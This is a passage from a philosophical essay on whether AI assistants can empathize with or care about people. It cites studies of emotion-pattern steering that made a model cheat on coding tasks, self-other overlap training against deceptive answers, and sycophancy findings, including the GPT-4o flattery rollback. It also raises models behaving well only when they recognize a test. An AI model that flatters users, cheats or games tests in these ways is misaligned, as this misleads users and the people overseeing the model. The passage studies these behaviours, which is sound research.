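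A researcher could check the man's answers against his heart rate and facial expression. The nearest equivalent for a machine is its internal activity, which can differ from what it writes. When Anthropic strengthened the "desperate" pattern in the programming tasks, the model cheated more, but in some cases its reasoning still read as calm and methodical. A model's report of an emotion would be better evidence if it changed whenever researchers changed the corresponding pattern without telling the model. In a related 2025 experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted patterns for various concepts into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model correctly named the concept about a fifth of the time. This suggests that what a model writes about itself can sometimes depend on its internal states, but it doesn't show that the model feels those states.

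### The premise that carries the weight

The argument depends mostly on premise 1. Premise 2 is hard to deny once separated from the claim about living bodies. Premise 3 is probably true of conscious feeling, though nobody knows how to test it. The evidence from Claude is too weak to overturn it, even for emotion in the functionalist's sense. So whether the assistant's inability to feel stops it from empathizing depends on whether empathy has to be shared feeling.

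Whether empathy requires feeling is partly a choice about how to use the word. The numb therapist empathizes in one common sense and not in another, and no discovery about her would show which sense is the real one. If we accept premise 1 as a definition, the argument proves only that the assistant lacks affective empathy. The assistant could still understand Ana's guilt, foresee that saying yes would relieve that guilt for a week, and help her write a reply she could live with.

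But the assistant would have to be careful about what it said about itself. "That sounds painful" is about Ana and may be true. "I'm so sorry" is harmless if she hears it as politeness. "It breaks my heart to read this" would be false, and it might lead her to confide more.

Ana might also miss sharing her grief with someone who has lost the same person. She and her sister Ruth are both grieving for their mother, like the parents in Scheler's example, who share one grief. If Ana tells Ruth that she is about to break her promise to their mother, Ruth may be angry with her or may cry, but the loss is hers too. Even an assistant that could feel grief couldn't share theirs in this way, because it would never have met their mother.

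## Whether modelling someone's interests amounts to caring about them

An assistant that can't share Ana's grief might still care about her, in the sense of being moved to help her for her own sake. An accurate model of what is good for her isn't enough for caring, since someone could use the same model against her.

Suppose Victor befriends Ana's father to inherit the old man's house. Victor notices that her father hates being hurried, misses his wife most on Sundays and is ashamed of needing help on the stairs. Victor drives him to the cemetery every Sunday and climbs the stairs slowly, as if his own knees hurt. For a year Victor may predict her father's wishes better than Ana does, and may also make him happier, but he stops visiting once her father signs a new will.

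Victor treated the father's good only as a means of getting the house. If he had cared about the father, that good would also have been a reason in itself, and it would still have mattered to him after the father signed. He would have considered the father's good and not just his mood, so he would sometimes have annoyed the father, for example by telling him to see a doctor. He would also have given the father's good some weight against his own convenience, though not always enough to outweigh it. Ana can care about her father and still decide not to take him in.

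More knowledge would not have turned Victor into a friend, because a real friend could have had exactly the same beliefs about the father and acted the same way for a year. Their behaviour differs only when acting for the father's good no longer helps to get the house. To find out whether a person or a machine cares about someone, we therefore have to find or create cases where helping that person no longer serves the helper's other goals.

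### Helping others and helping oneself

Psychologists have run experiments to test whether people ever help others for the other person's sake. Daniel Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis holds that people do so when they feel empathic concern. A more cynical explanation is that people help to relieve their own distress at watching someone suffer. In a 1981 study by Batson and his colleagues, 44 women watched a student called Elaine apparently receiving electric shocks. They could then offer to take the remaining shocks for her. Some were free to leave if they refused, while others would have to go on watching. To vary the women's concern, the researchers described Elaine to each woman as either similar to her or different from her.

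| Share who took Elaine's place | Free to leave | Had to go on watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the participant | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the participant | 91% | 82% |

If a woman was free to leave and only wanted to stop feeling bad, she could leave. Most of those who thought Elaine was unlike them did, but those who thought she was like them nearly always helped.

Robert Cialdini and his colleagues proposed another explanation in 1997. People feel most concern for those they are close to, and closeness may also make them see part of themselves in the other person, so helping that person would be a way of helping themselves. The researchers asked students to imagine that a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a relative needed help, for instance after an eviction. Students who felt more concern offered more help, but concern predicted little once the researchers accounted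 for how much the students felt at one with the person, measured partly with Aron's overlapping circles.

Batson's group replied the same year with experiments that varied merging and concern separately. Students heard about Katie Banks, who was raising her younger brother and sister after their parents' death. Some heard that she attended their university and others that she attended a different one. The researchers also asked some students to imagine her feelings and others to listen objectively. Merging should be easier with someone from one's own university, so if merging explained why concern leads to help, concern should have had less effect when Katie attended a different one. But concern increased helping by about as much in both cases.

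This is good evidence against merging, but it didn't end the dispute. In 2002 Jon Maner, Cialdini and others again found that concern didn't predict helping after controlling for oneness and sadness. But the women in Batson's experiment with Kayla felt less concern for a student like themselves than for a puppy, which counts against the idea that concern depends on seeing oneself in the other.

The philosopher Joshua May argued in 2011 that the idea of merging is unclear. If Ana couldn't tell herself from her father, she would be too confused to help him up the stairs. If she only gives his comfort the kind of weight she gives her own, she is treating his good as a reason in itself, which is what caring about him means. So merging in this weaker sense may describe care rather than explain it away.

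### Rewards that spill over to others

Some AI researchers hope that care could arise in machines through a similar kind of overlap. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy is a natural by-product of the way that mammals, and perhaps future AI systems, learn what is good for them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent experiences reward or pain in only a few of the situations it could meet. To plan ahead, it needs a reward model, which predicts how good or bad other situations would be.
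2. The reward model works from the agent's internal description of a situation. An efficient description uses much the same features for pain whoever is in pain, because separate concepts for oneself and others would take about twice as much storage and data.
3. The agent's description of Ruth in pain is therefore similar to its description of itself in pain.
4. A reward model that treats similar descriptions alike will predict that both situations are bad.
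5. The agent will try to prevent Ruth's pain, although nobody designed it to care about her.

The second step is plausible, and if it is right, we would expect to find mirror neurons. The argument would also explain why people usually feel more for those who resemble them. However, Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, objected that further learning would correct the mistake in step 4. An agent that likes chocolate might at first expect a reward when it sees someone else eat some. But it gets no reward because it isn't the one eating, and its reward model learns not to expect one.

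Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for charging its battery, and its reward model at first predicts 0.6 when another robot charges. If each charge that brings the first robot no reward cuts the prediction by 10%, the prediction falls to 0.07 after twenty. Adults still wince when a stranger gets punched, so Byrnes thinks the human brain must have some special way of protecting this response. A machine would also need a way to keep its response to others from fading.

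Millidge partly agreed. He thought people do lose some empathy with experience, but suggested that the brain may supply a real reward or punishment when it detects someone else's feeling, depending on whether that person is a friend or an enemy. That would stop the response from fading. If so, the overlap alone isn't care, and caring about Ruth would depend mostly on whatever makes her pain register as bad. Byrnes pointed out that people can feel envy when they notice another person's happiness, and pleasure when they notice an enemy's misfortune.

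A recent experiment keeps these two parts separate. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained simulated agents to play games in which selfish behaviour leaves everyone worse off. In one of them, agents collect apples, but the apples stop growing unless somebody cleans the river, which earns nothing. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees other agents do. It never trains this model on others' experiences, so the correction that Byrnes described doesn't happen. The agent then tries to maximize a total that includes a social term, which in its simplest version is

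total = own reward + α × average estimated outcome of the others

The number α (alpha) sets how much the others' gains count towards an agent's total. Suppose an agent loses 1 apple by cleaning and each of the others gains 3. With α at 0.5, cleaning adds 0.5 to the agent's total, so it cleans. With α at 0, cleaning reduces the total by 1, so it doesn't clean, although it predicts the others' gains just as accurately. If α were negative, it would give up apples to keep the river dirty. Agents with the same model of others can therefore act kindly, indifferently or spitefully, depending on α.

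In all three of Mohamed and colleagues' games, agents with a social term learned to cooperate, including in settings where agents without one failed. In the river game, some agents with the term produced more than agents that could see each other's true rewards. But in the most productive groups, one agent often ended up with almost nothing. The agents also judge what is good for others by their own tastes. That works when everybody likes apples, but an assistant that imagined itself in the father's place might conclude that any well-heated room would do.

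An agent could also be made to care by building it so that another's distress directly harms it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) reports a simulation in which each agent had to keep its own internal state healthy. Being able to observe a partner's state did not lead agents to help. They helped only when their own state was tied to their partner's, so that a partner in trouble made them worse off.

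This supports the view that knowing about someone's distress isn't enough. But the agents that helped were still acting to keep themselves healthy, like the women who took Elaine's place because they couldn't leave. Researchers could give such agents a way to leave by making it easier to switch off the connection than to help. An agent that acted only to keep itself healthy would switch it off.

### Wanting what someone else wants

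A different proposal is to make a machine value other people's preferences directly. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (Sotala, 2023) suggests that human care works this way. On this account, people constantly simulate what others want, even when carrying a table together without discussing who takes which end. When they care about someone, they also find it rewarding in itself that the simulated person gets what they want. Sotala has no interest in ball-jointed dolls but is happy when a friend who collects them gets a new one, and would want to know if she lost interest in them.

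This describes care better than an overlap of rewards does, because the friend's tastes can be quite different from Sotala's. Sotala adds that an AI system needs to simulate people anyway to follow instructions well. Most of what care requires would then develop as systems became more capable, and engineers would only have to add the component that values what the simulated person wants.

The difficulty is in that last component. One of Sotala's own examples is a servant who hates his master but simulates the master's wishes, perhaps extremely well, to avoid punishment. A critic replied to the post that an advanced system would also understand "not killing everyone", and that one could just as easily say engineers need only add a component that values it. Nobody knows how to add either component so that it works reliably in unfamiliar situations. Sotala answered that simulating preferences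 may have a simpler and more natural basis, so a small change to the reward might be enough, but admitted not knowing what that change would be.

The proposal also aims to satisfy preferences rather than interests, so an assistant built on it would help Ana say yes to Ruth even if doing so would make Ana ill. Sotala notes that people sometimes override a young child's wishes because they expect the child to be grateful later, and that the rules for this vary between cultures. For an adult like Ana, caring might mean warning her and then helping her do what she has decided.

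Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, proposes making kindness an explicit objective. The system would try to maximize the present and future rewards of everyone it knows about, with later rewards counting for less. It would do this for its own sake and not to please a trainer, as someone who cares would. But the system has to estimate people's rewards, and Hewson assumes that these are similar to its own. That assumption is doubtful when a language model is estimating what is good for a person, and if the estimates are wrong, the system will pursue the wrong things.

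### Training a model to treat others like itself

Self-other overlap training is meant to create the overlap that Millidge expected to arise naturally. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took the idea from brain research. For example, when people who donate a kidney to a stranger see someone else in pain, their brain activity resembles their response to their own pain more closely than it does in other people. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model would be less deceptive if its internal activity were more similar when it processes information about itself and about others.

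They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one, the model itself wants to steal an item and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal it, and the model has to recommend a room to Bob. The researchers recorded the model's activity at one layer for each prompt and trained it to reduce the difference. The loss is the mean squared error:

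loss = average of (self activity − other activity)²

Suppose the layer had only two units, with activities of 0.2 and 0.8 for the prompt about the model and 0.6 and 0.2 for the one about Bob. The differences are 0.4 and 0.6, their squares are 0.16 and 0.36, and the loss is the mean of the squares, 0.26. The loss would be zero if both units had the same activities for the two prompts.

In the test, the model and Bob are in a house with a cheap object in one room and an expensive one in another. Both want to steal the expensive object, but only the model knows where it is. Bob asks which room to go to. The researchers counted the model's answer as deceptive if it sent him to the room with the cheap object.

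| Model | Deceptive before training | With an instruction to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

Deception fell sharply in all three models, and their scores on a general test of ability hardly changed. The models also still distinguished Bob's view from their own. When the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, the two smaller models always correctly identified where Bob thought it was, and the largest did so 95 per cent of the time.

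The results were less consistent in other stories. In a treasure hunt against Bob, the two larger models stopped deceiving him altogether, but Mistral still deceived him 99.7 per cent of the time. Mistral's behaviour also depended a good deal on wording, and changing the burglar's name to Oliver raised its baseline rate of deception from 73.6 to 86.4 per cent. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that the same model's rate fell from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simple, and suggest testing models that have learned to hide their aims over long periods.

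All three language models are now old, and self-other overlap still lacks a firm theoretical basis. Kuhn and colleagues, who trained a system to recognize agents by starting from a copy of an agent, called the method "primarily intuition-driven" in August 2026. They objected that it depends on correctly identifying which activity represents the self and which represents others. They hope eventually to have a system that not only infers what other agents are doing but also combines its own policy with theirs, which they describe as a propensity to care.

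Even if the method reduced deception everywhere, that would not show that the models cared about anyone. A model does well on the test by helping a burglar find something valuable, and neither answer shows any concern for the owner. Honesty and care don't always go together in ordinary life either. A debt collector may tell the exact truth to people whose troubles bore him, while Ana tells her father she is fine partly because she doesn't want to worry him.

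The training may produce honesty for reasons that have little to do with the other person's good. If the model processes a question from Bob as though it were advising itself, it will name the room it would want to know about. The loss is also symmetric, so a model could reduce it by treating itself more like Bob, and it assigns no value to the interests of either.

This is clearest in a second experiment, in which a simulated blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal and a red agent, which didn't know, followed it. The blue agent was rewarded for luring the red agent to the wrong landmark, and learned to do so. Carauleanu and colleagues then trained the blue agent to make its activity when the red agent was in view more like its activity when the red agent was out of view. Afterwards it behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. But an agent trained in this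 way may just be paying less attention to whether another agent is there, which would stop it deceiving the other agent without making it care about that agent's interests.

### Pleasing and caring

Sycophancy is a better test of care than deception is. An assistant that wants to please Ana and one that cares about her will behave the same way as long as she likes hearing what is good for her, but they should differ when she doesn't. If she describes a quarrel with Ruth and asks who was right, an assistant that cares might remind her that Ruth nursed their mother for a year, even if Ana would rather not think about it.

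Language models have often failed this test. Myra Cheng and her colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that eleven models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from an online forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases. In a related 2025 study, Cheng and others gave models both sides of the same conflict. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told each person that they weren't at fault.

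Such answers can affect what people do. Cheng's group ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. People who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends than people who talked to a less agreeable one. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. If Ana rated her assistant after each conversation, her ratings might therefore train it to agree with her, which could make her quarrels with Ruth worse.

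Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users so much. The company later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which seems to have weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. Victor had a plan, but a system can learn to put people's approval ahead of their good without one.

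Making a model sound more caring can make it less reliable. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models, including GPT-4o, to give warmer replies, and tested them on factual and medical questions. The warmer models' error rates were about 7 percentage points higher on average, and the gap grew to about 12 points when the user's message expressed sadness. The models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Training the models the same way to give colder replies didn't have this effect, so the additional training alone can't explain the drop in reliability.

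Bollepally and colleagues cite a related finding that models trained on human feedback reliably produce positive emotional language but do worse with negative emotions. They suggest that a reply can seem empathetic because of a pattern learned in training, even if the model has no robust representation of what the user feels. Ana would be most likely to get a comforting but false reply when she most needed the truth, for example if she wrote in tears one night that she was sure she could lift her father by now.

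These rates come from models that are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6 per cent of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5 per cent. But a low rate wouldn't prove that a model cared. A model could learn to disagree because its trainers reward disagreement, just as Victor would have been blunt with Ana's father if he had liked blunt people. Flattery doesn't always show a lack of care, either. A loving parent might praise their daughter's terrible novel because they can't bear to see her disappointed.

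We can learn more from what an assistant's answers depend on than from how often it agrees. A tester could describe the quarrel twice with the same facts, once as Ana and once as Ruth. An assistant that cared about its user might be gentler with each sister about her own faults, but it shouldn't tell both that the other should apologize. The tester could also change what would be good for Ana without changing her wishes. If her surgeon cleared her to lift things, the warning about her father should disappear, whether or not she had liked hearing it.

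### Caring about one person in particular

Symons and Sanwoolu's *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?* argues that close relationships partly consist of special obligations, which people owe to some individuals and not to others. A parent who never favoured his own child would not really be acting as her parent. If she forgets her lunch, he should take it to her at school rather than divide it equally among all the children there who have nothing to eat, although they are just as hungry. Similarly, an elderly father would not be satisfied with a daughter who cared about him only as much as about every other old man.

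Symons and Sanwoolu give two reasons why an AI system can't take on such obligations. The first is that human attention is limited. When Ruth spends a year nursing her mother, she gives up whatever else she could have done with that year, which is part of what makes her care valuable. A system that talks to thousands of people at once gives up nothing by talking to Ana. They think the system differs in this respect even from a human who only pretends to love someone. He still gives up his own limited time, and he might come to love the person, as Victor could have grown fond of Ana's father during all those Sundays.

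Symons and Sanwoolu argue that it would not be enough for engineers to limit how many people a system deals with, or to make it tire. The system would also have to weigh special obligations against fairness to everyone else. They imagine Parentbot, which acts as a parent to thousands of children and treats each one as its favourite. When two of them compete for the same college place, Parentbot can't favour both. If it quietly arranges a fair result, neither child is special to it any longer, and it has interfered with a competition that the children wanted to win for themselves.

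Their second reason is that machine learning adjusts a system to improve a single number. They conclude that such a system must reduce every kind of value to one scale, whereas a person can decide that a promise matters more than a pleasure without measuring both in the same units. They seem to confuse how a system learned with how it decides. Natural selection also has roughly a single measure, how many copies of a gene are left, but it produced people who can be torn between a promise and their health. Training a language model to reduce one number doesn't show that it compares Ana's promise with her recovery on a single scale.

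The argument from limited attention is better, but it applies more to friendship and family than to care in general. A nurse can care about a patient she met that morning and will never see again, even though she would have cared just as much about anyone else in that bed. She wants him to recover for his own sake, but he would be wrong to think of her as family. Similarly, an assistant might care about Ana as a good nurse would, without having a sister's obligations.

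An assistant can also be partial in some respects. The language model may serve millions of people, but Ana's messages, memories and instructions belong to an assistant that acts only for her, and as her delegate it owes her some loyalty. If Ruth used the same model, her assistant would favour Ruth. This is less strange than Parentbot, because the sisters would know that each assistant worked for one of them. Hewson's objective adds up everyone's rewards equally, so it gives Ana no special place. Sotala worries about the opposite mistake, a system that learns to fulfil the preferences of one person or a small group and is indifferent to everyone else. Such a delegate could endanger Ana's father if she stopped caring about him.

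### Whether it matters where the concern came from

Anthropic says it hopes its Claude models have warmth and care for the people they deal with. A 2026 forum post, *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?*, argues that any such concern is unlike ours because its origin is different. According to the post, human care has two sources. People evolved in groups of relatives, so helping others often helped copies of their own genes, and they have similar brains, so seeing a friend in despair makes them feel some of that despair. Claude has neither source. It learned to predict what a caring character would write, and further training reinforced that character.

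The post illustrates the difference between modelling someone's interests and caring about them with the example of an actor. He follows a grieving man for a week and imitates him so well that nobody can tell them apart. A doctor then offers to cure the man's dying mother for $100,000, which is all he has, and the man pays at once. The actor refuses the same offer because she isn't his mother and he was only doing a job. By analogy, Claude might behave like someone who cares until it had far more power or until caring required a sacrifice.

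Some readers objected that the actor has a life and aims apart from his part, while a language model that has only learned to continue text does not. Further training might then shape a character with no actor behind it who could step out of the role. Another objection was that training one network to reproduce another's behaviour usually transfers much of what produced that behaviour, so training on human writing might transfer something like human concern. Neither objection shows that training has transferred care to a model. The post's author replied that a model which represents emotions well may still lack what makes people care.

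The evolutionary part of the argument is weaker. A reader pointed out that two random members of a hunter-gatherer band would share only about 1 or 2 per cent of their genes through recent descent, too little to explain why people help each other so much. The author answered that cooperation probably began among relatives and then spread. If so, human care already extends beyond the relatives it first evolved to help. Adoptive parents love unrelated children, and nobody thinks their love is fake because care began among relatives. For the same reason, the strange origin of Claude's concern doesn't make it fake.

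The origin can still be evidence about what a system will do in new situations. We have known many people who gave up money, sleep or a career for someone they loved, so we have some idea how far human care extends. We have much less experience of this kind with AI systems. The post suggests that the most important case, in which a system could take control of the world, cannot be tested safely. Readers replied that if a system's care were going to fail, it would probably fail in smaller cases first, and that researchers could look for this in elaborate simulated worlds. But models often recognize tests, and a model that wanted to seem caring would have good reason to behave well in them.

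Ana's assistant could face a small case of this kind without any simulation. Suppose she tells it her worries every night after her operation, then starts talking to Ruth on the phone instead. This is good for Ana, but she uses the assistant less and rates it less often. Just before Ruth usually rang, a system that had learned to keep Ana's approval might begin asking how she was feeling. A system that valued her good for its own sake would leave her evenings free and remind her to ring Ruth if she forgot.

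## How people judge empathy that comes from a machine

Ana may not care why her assistant reminds her to ring Ruth, as long as she feels understood when she talks to it. The recipient-based view defines empathy by whether the recipient is heard, understood and helped, whatever goes on inside the giver. If this view is right, the argument from feeling fails, because a machine that felt nothing could still provide all three.

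Few researchers hold the view so strongly. Inzlicht and colleagues come near it when they praise AI that simulates empathy. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, accept that AI has no genuine concern for anyone, but see a reasonable case for asking instead whether the recipient feels cared for and comforted. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE-7*, go further and treat AI empathy as a matter of how the system behaves and how its user perceives that behavior.

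Turkle calls what such machines offer "pretend empathy". In a 2012 talk she described an elderly woman who had lost a child, talking about the loss to a robot shaped like a baby seal. The robot seemed to follow what she said, and it comforted her. Many onlookers were impressed, but Turkle objected that the woman was trying to make sense of her life with a machine that had no experience of human life. Someone who holds the recipient-based view can reply that the woman needed comfort and got it. But the seal could hardly have understood her story, so they also have to say whether feeling understood is enough.

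### Rating replies without knowing the writer

People who don't know who wrote a reply usually rate the machine's as more empathic. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed fifteen studies that compared chatbots' replies to patients with those of doctors, nurses and other staff. In thirteen, raters found at least one chatbot significantly more empathic. Across the studies with data suitable for combining, chatbots scored an average of 0.87 standard deviations higher, which means a randomly chosen chatbot reply would have about a 73 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human one.

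The AI replies were often compared with weak human ones. In a 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues, clinicians judged 45.1 per cent of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6 per cent of the physicians'. The physicians had been answering strangers on Reddit, unpaid, and may have wanted mainly to get the facts across. Length also affects ratings. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full answers scored higher than the clinicians' answers, but the scores for its brief answers did not differ significantly from the clinicians' scores.

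Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that raters judged AI replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when the raters knew which were which. Doctors being hurried therefore doesn't fully explain why AI replies are rated higher.

None of the raters in Howcroft and colleagues' review was the patient who had asked the question. Fourteen of the fifteen studies also used unvalidated measures, often a single question such as "how empathetic is this response?" Clinicians answered their own patients, with access to the patients' records, in only two studies. Dermatologists did better than ChatGPT in one, and staff at an internal medicine clinic did worse in the other. The review therefore provides very little evidence about how a chatbot compares with someone who knows the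 patient.

### Labels and choices

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether people value an empathic reply more when they think a human wrote it. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI wrote all the replies to people's emotional situations, but the researchers labelled some as human. People rated the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The label mattered most for replies that emphasized shared feeling and care, perhaps because people will believe that a machine understands their problem but not that it feels sad for them. Participants also gave lower ratings to replies labelled as human when they suspected that the person had used AI.

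People rate replies written by AI more highly than replies written by humans, but telling them that a reply came from AI lowers its rating. The two effects roughly cancelled out in a 2024 study by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak. Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that people in that study felt equally heard by AI and by humans when every reply was labelled accurately.

Unlike most research of this kind, the four studies by Wenger and colleagues let participants choose whether a human or an AI replied to them. In the first three, people imagined a painful event or, in some cases in the third, a happy one. In one scenario, they went to tell their father how much they loved him and found that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that actually came from that source. In the fourth study, they described six situations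 from their own lives, chose a source for each, and later received replies to one or two of them.

| Study | Who wrote the human replies | Chose human | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | Crisis responders and other writers picked for quality | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | Paid strangers, each answering one person | 58.4% | 0.26 |

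Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". It need not be a contradiction, since someone may think a studio recording is better sung than the local choir's concert and still buy a ticket for the concert. The preference for humans was mild, and in the first and fourth studies about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. Participants in the experiments by Rubin and colleagues seem to have preferred humans more strongly. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that they were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply instead of getting an immediate one from a chatbot.

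The comparison of ratings isn't entirely fair to the human writers, because people rated AI replies only when they had chosen the AI. If Ana asked the AI about an argument with her landlord and a human about her mother's death, the human would have the harder reply to write. The AI's lead also shrank to a fifth of a point when the human replies were good.

### Whether empathy has to cost something

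The psychologist Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, gave a reason for preferring human empathy in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Empathizing takes effort, so people can't do it for everyone and have to be selective.
2. When someone makes the effort for you, this is a sign that you matter to them.
3. Much of the value of receiving empathy comes from that sign.
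4. An AI system answers everybody, and it costs the system no emotional effort.
5. Its replies therefore lack much of what people value in empathy.

Good evidence supports the premise that empathizing takes effort. In experiments that Daryl Cameron and colleagues published in 2019, people could either describe a stranger in a photograph or try to feel what the stranger felt. They mostly chose to describe the stranger, and found empathizing harder. But it isn't hard for everyone. A midwife who has calmed frightened women for thirty years may now empathize without effort, and be as kind to women who are rude to her as to those who are grateful.

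The midwife's kindness is a problem for the third premise. It takes her little effort and she gives it to everyone, so no patient can take it as a sign that she is special. A woman in labour may value it more because she doesn't have to be likeable to get it. Perry could answer that the midwife still gives up her time, and that the woman may get something else from her husband, who has stayed in the room even though he faints at the sight of blood. That seems right, but then effort and selectivity explain only why people want empathy from those close to them, not why they would want it from a human stranger more than from a machine.

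Evidence on effort is mixed. In the second study by Wenger and colleagues, each extra point of perceived effort on a five-point scale was associated with an empathy rating 1.00 points higher for human replies and 0.59 points higher for AI replies. So people do associate empathy with effort, more closely when the writer is human, though they may simply assume that a reply they like took effort. Participants also rated the AI's effort 0.78 points higher than the humans', the opposite of what Perry's argument would lead us to expect. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger says it is unclear whether participants really perceived effort or answered as if the AI were a person. They may have been estimating how long such a reply would take someone to write. Either way, premise 4 can be true of a machine without its users noticing.

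The label experiments fit Perry's conclusion, but they can't show that people prefer human empathy because of the time and effort it takes. Readers who see the label "human" infer that the writer spent time on them, but also that the writer has feelings and has perhaps lost somebody too. Selectivity can't explain the preference in the experiments by Wenger and colleagues, because none of the human writers had chosen whom they wrote to. They wrote because it was their job or because the researchers paid them, and people still preferred them.

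A better test would tell everyone that a human wrote the reply, but vary whether the writer spent one minute or twenty on it, and whether the writer picked their message out of a hundred or answered all hundred. If people valued the one-minute reply from the writer who answered everybody no more than a chatbot's, Perry would be largely right. If they still preferred the human's reply, they would seem to want a person regardless of how much time the writer spent or whether the writer chose them.

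Her argument does apply to Ruth. If Ruth writes Ana three misspelt lines at midnight, after a day of looking after their father, Ana knows the effort they took, as long as she believes Ruth wrote them. In Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Perry worries that once people assume AI wrote every message, the sense of sincerity may disappear, along with the emotional connection.

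### What the ratings measure

A high rating might mean that the model understood the writer's situation unusually well, or that it has learned what a sympathetic reply looks like. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) give evidence for the second explanation in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. They divided empathic writing into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what someone said, validating their feelings and offering advice. They marked where each tactic occurred in 3,265 replies by six models and 1,290 by people, all to Reddit posts.

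Most of the models' replies followed a single template: an optional expression of feeling ("I'm so sorry to hear that"), paraphrase and validation, sometimes encouragement, then advice, information and more paraphrase. In the first of two samples, the opening pattern matched 88 to 92 per cent of the models' replies and 61 per cent of the human ones. A longer version matched 83 to 90 per cent of the models' replies and covered most of the text in those replies. On replies the researchers had held back, it matched 60 to 83 per cent.

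The models also left out things that people do. In the first sample, no model mentioned a similar experience of its own, while 17 per cent of the hired human writers did. In the second, 68 per cent of the Reddit users did. More surprisingly, the models rarely asked questions. The share of their replies that contained one ranged from 1 to 11 per cent.

A reply can follow a template and still be good. Medical schools teach students a sequence for breaking bad news, and most letters of condolence are alike. But a model could rearrange what Ana had just typed to tell her that she sounds torn between her health and her promise, that anyone would feel guilty, and that she might look into paid care. A rater who saw this reply once might give it the top score. Ana might find it less impressive the fifth time, and it leaves out the question of whether a carer would still count as a stranger after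 three months.

*HEART* (2026) set a harder task than answering a single post, which was to write the next reply in a conversation between someone in distress and a supporter. It compared replies by sixteen models with replies by people across 300 conversations. Raters who didn't know the source preferred the model in 46.8 per cent of the comparisons and the human in 35.8 per cent, and the rest were ties. Eight of the models ranked above the best human entry. However, the human replies all came from only twelve people, and several of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose model came second.

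People did better at changing their tone, offering a new view of the problem, and saying openly when something in the conversation was going wrong. Their advantage was clearest when the distressed person pushed back, as Ruth might if Ana's assistant answered her anger with another warm paragraph. Only 20 of the 300 conversations were difficult in this way, so a model could do badly on all of them and still score well overall.

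Researchers increasingly use language models as raters too. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowdworkers and models judge 200 conversations on 21 questions. They measured agreement with a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Median agreement was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and a model. Crowdworkers agreed with the experts less.

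Experts agreed well on things they could point to in the text, such as practical advice (0.77). They agreed much less on whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings (0.29), which is close to how the recipient-based view defines empathy. A model's agreement with the experts on this question therefore doesn't show that it meets a shared standard.

In *HEART*'s comparisons, when models and people disagreed, the models tended to favour warm replies that weren't specific to the conversation. Using such a model's preferences to train an assistant might therefore lead it to give more of these replies.

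### Rating one's own conversations

Nearly all of these studies used short replies to strangers, so they couldn't test whether the writer knew anything about the person's life. Suh and colleagues came a little closer to testing this. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company held 695 conversations with one of four AI assistants, whenever they wanted help with a task or with trouble at work or at home. They then rated their own conversations on seven aspects of empathy, including contextual understanding (whether the assistant took account of their circumstances) and relational continuity (whether it remembered and used what they had said before).

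These two aspects had the lowest average ratings, 3.85 and 3.83 out of 5, while the appropriateness of the response had the highest, 4.13. The differences are small, and ratings on all seven aspects were so closely correlated that people may have been reporting one general impression. The users' comments are more informative. One user, whose dog was behaving oddly, felt heard because the assistant recalled a remark about cutting walks short. Another felt guilty and heartbroken about suing a sister, and the assistant apologized, said it couldn't help and suggested a professional. The user called this a cry for help met with "I can't help you".

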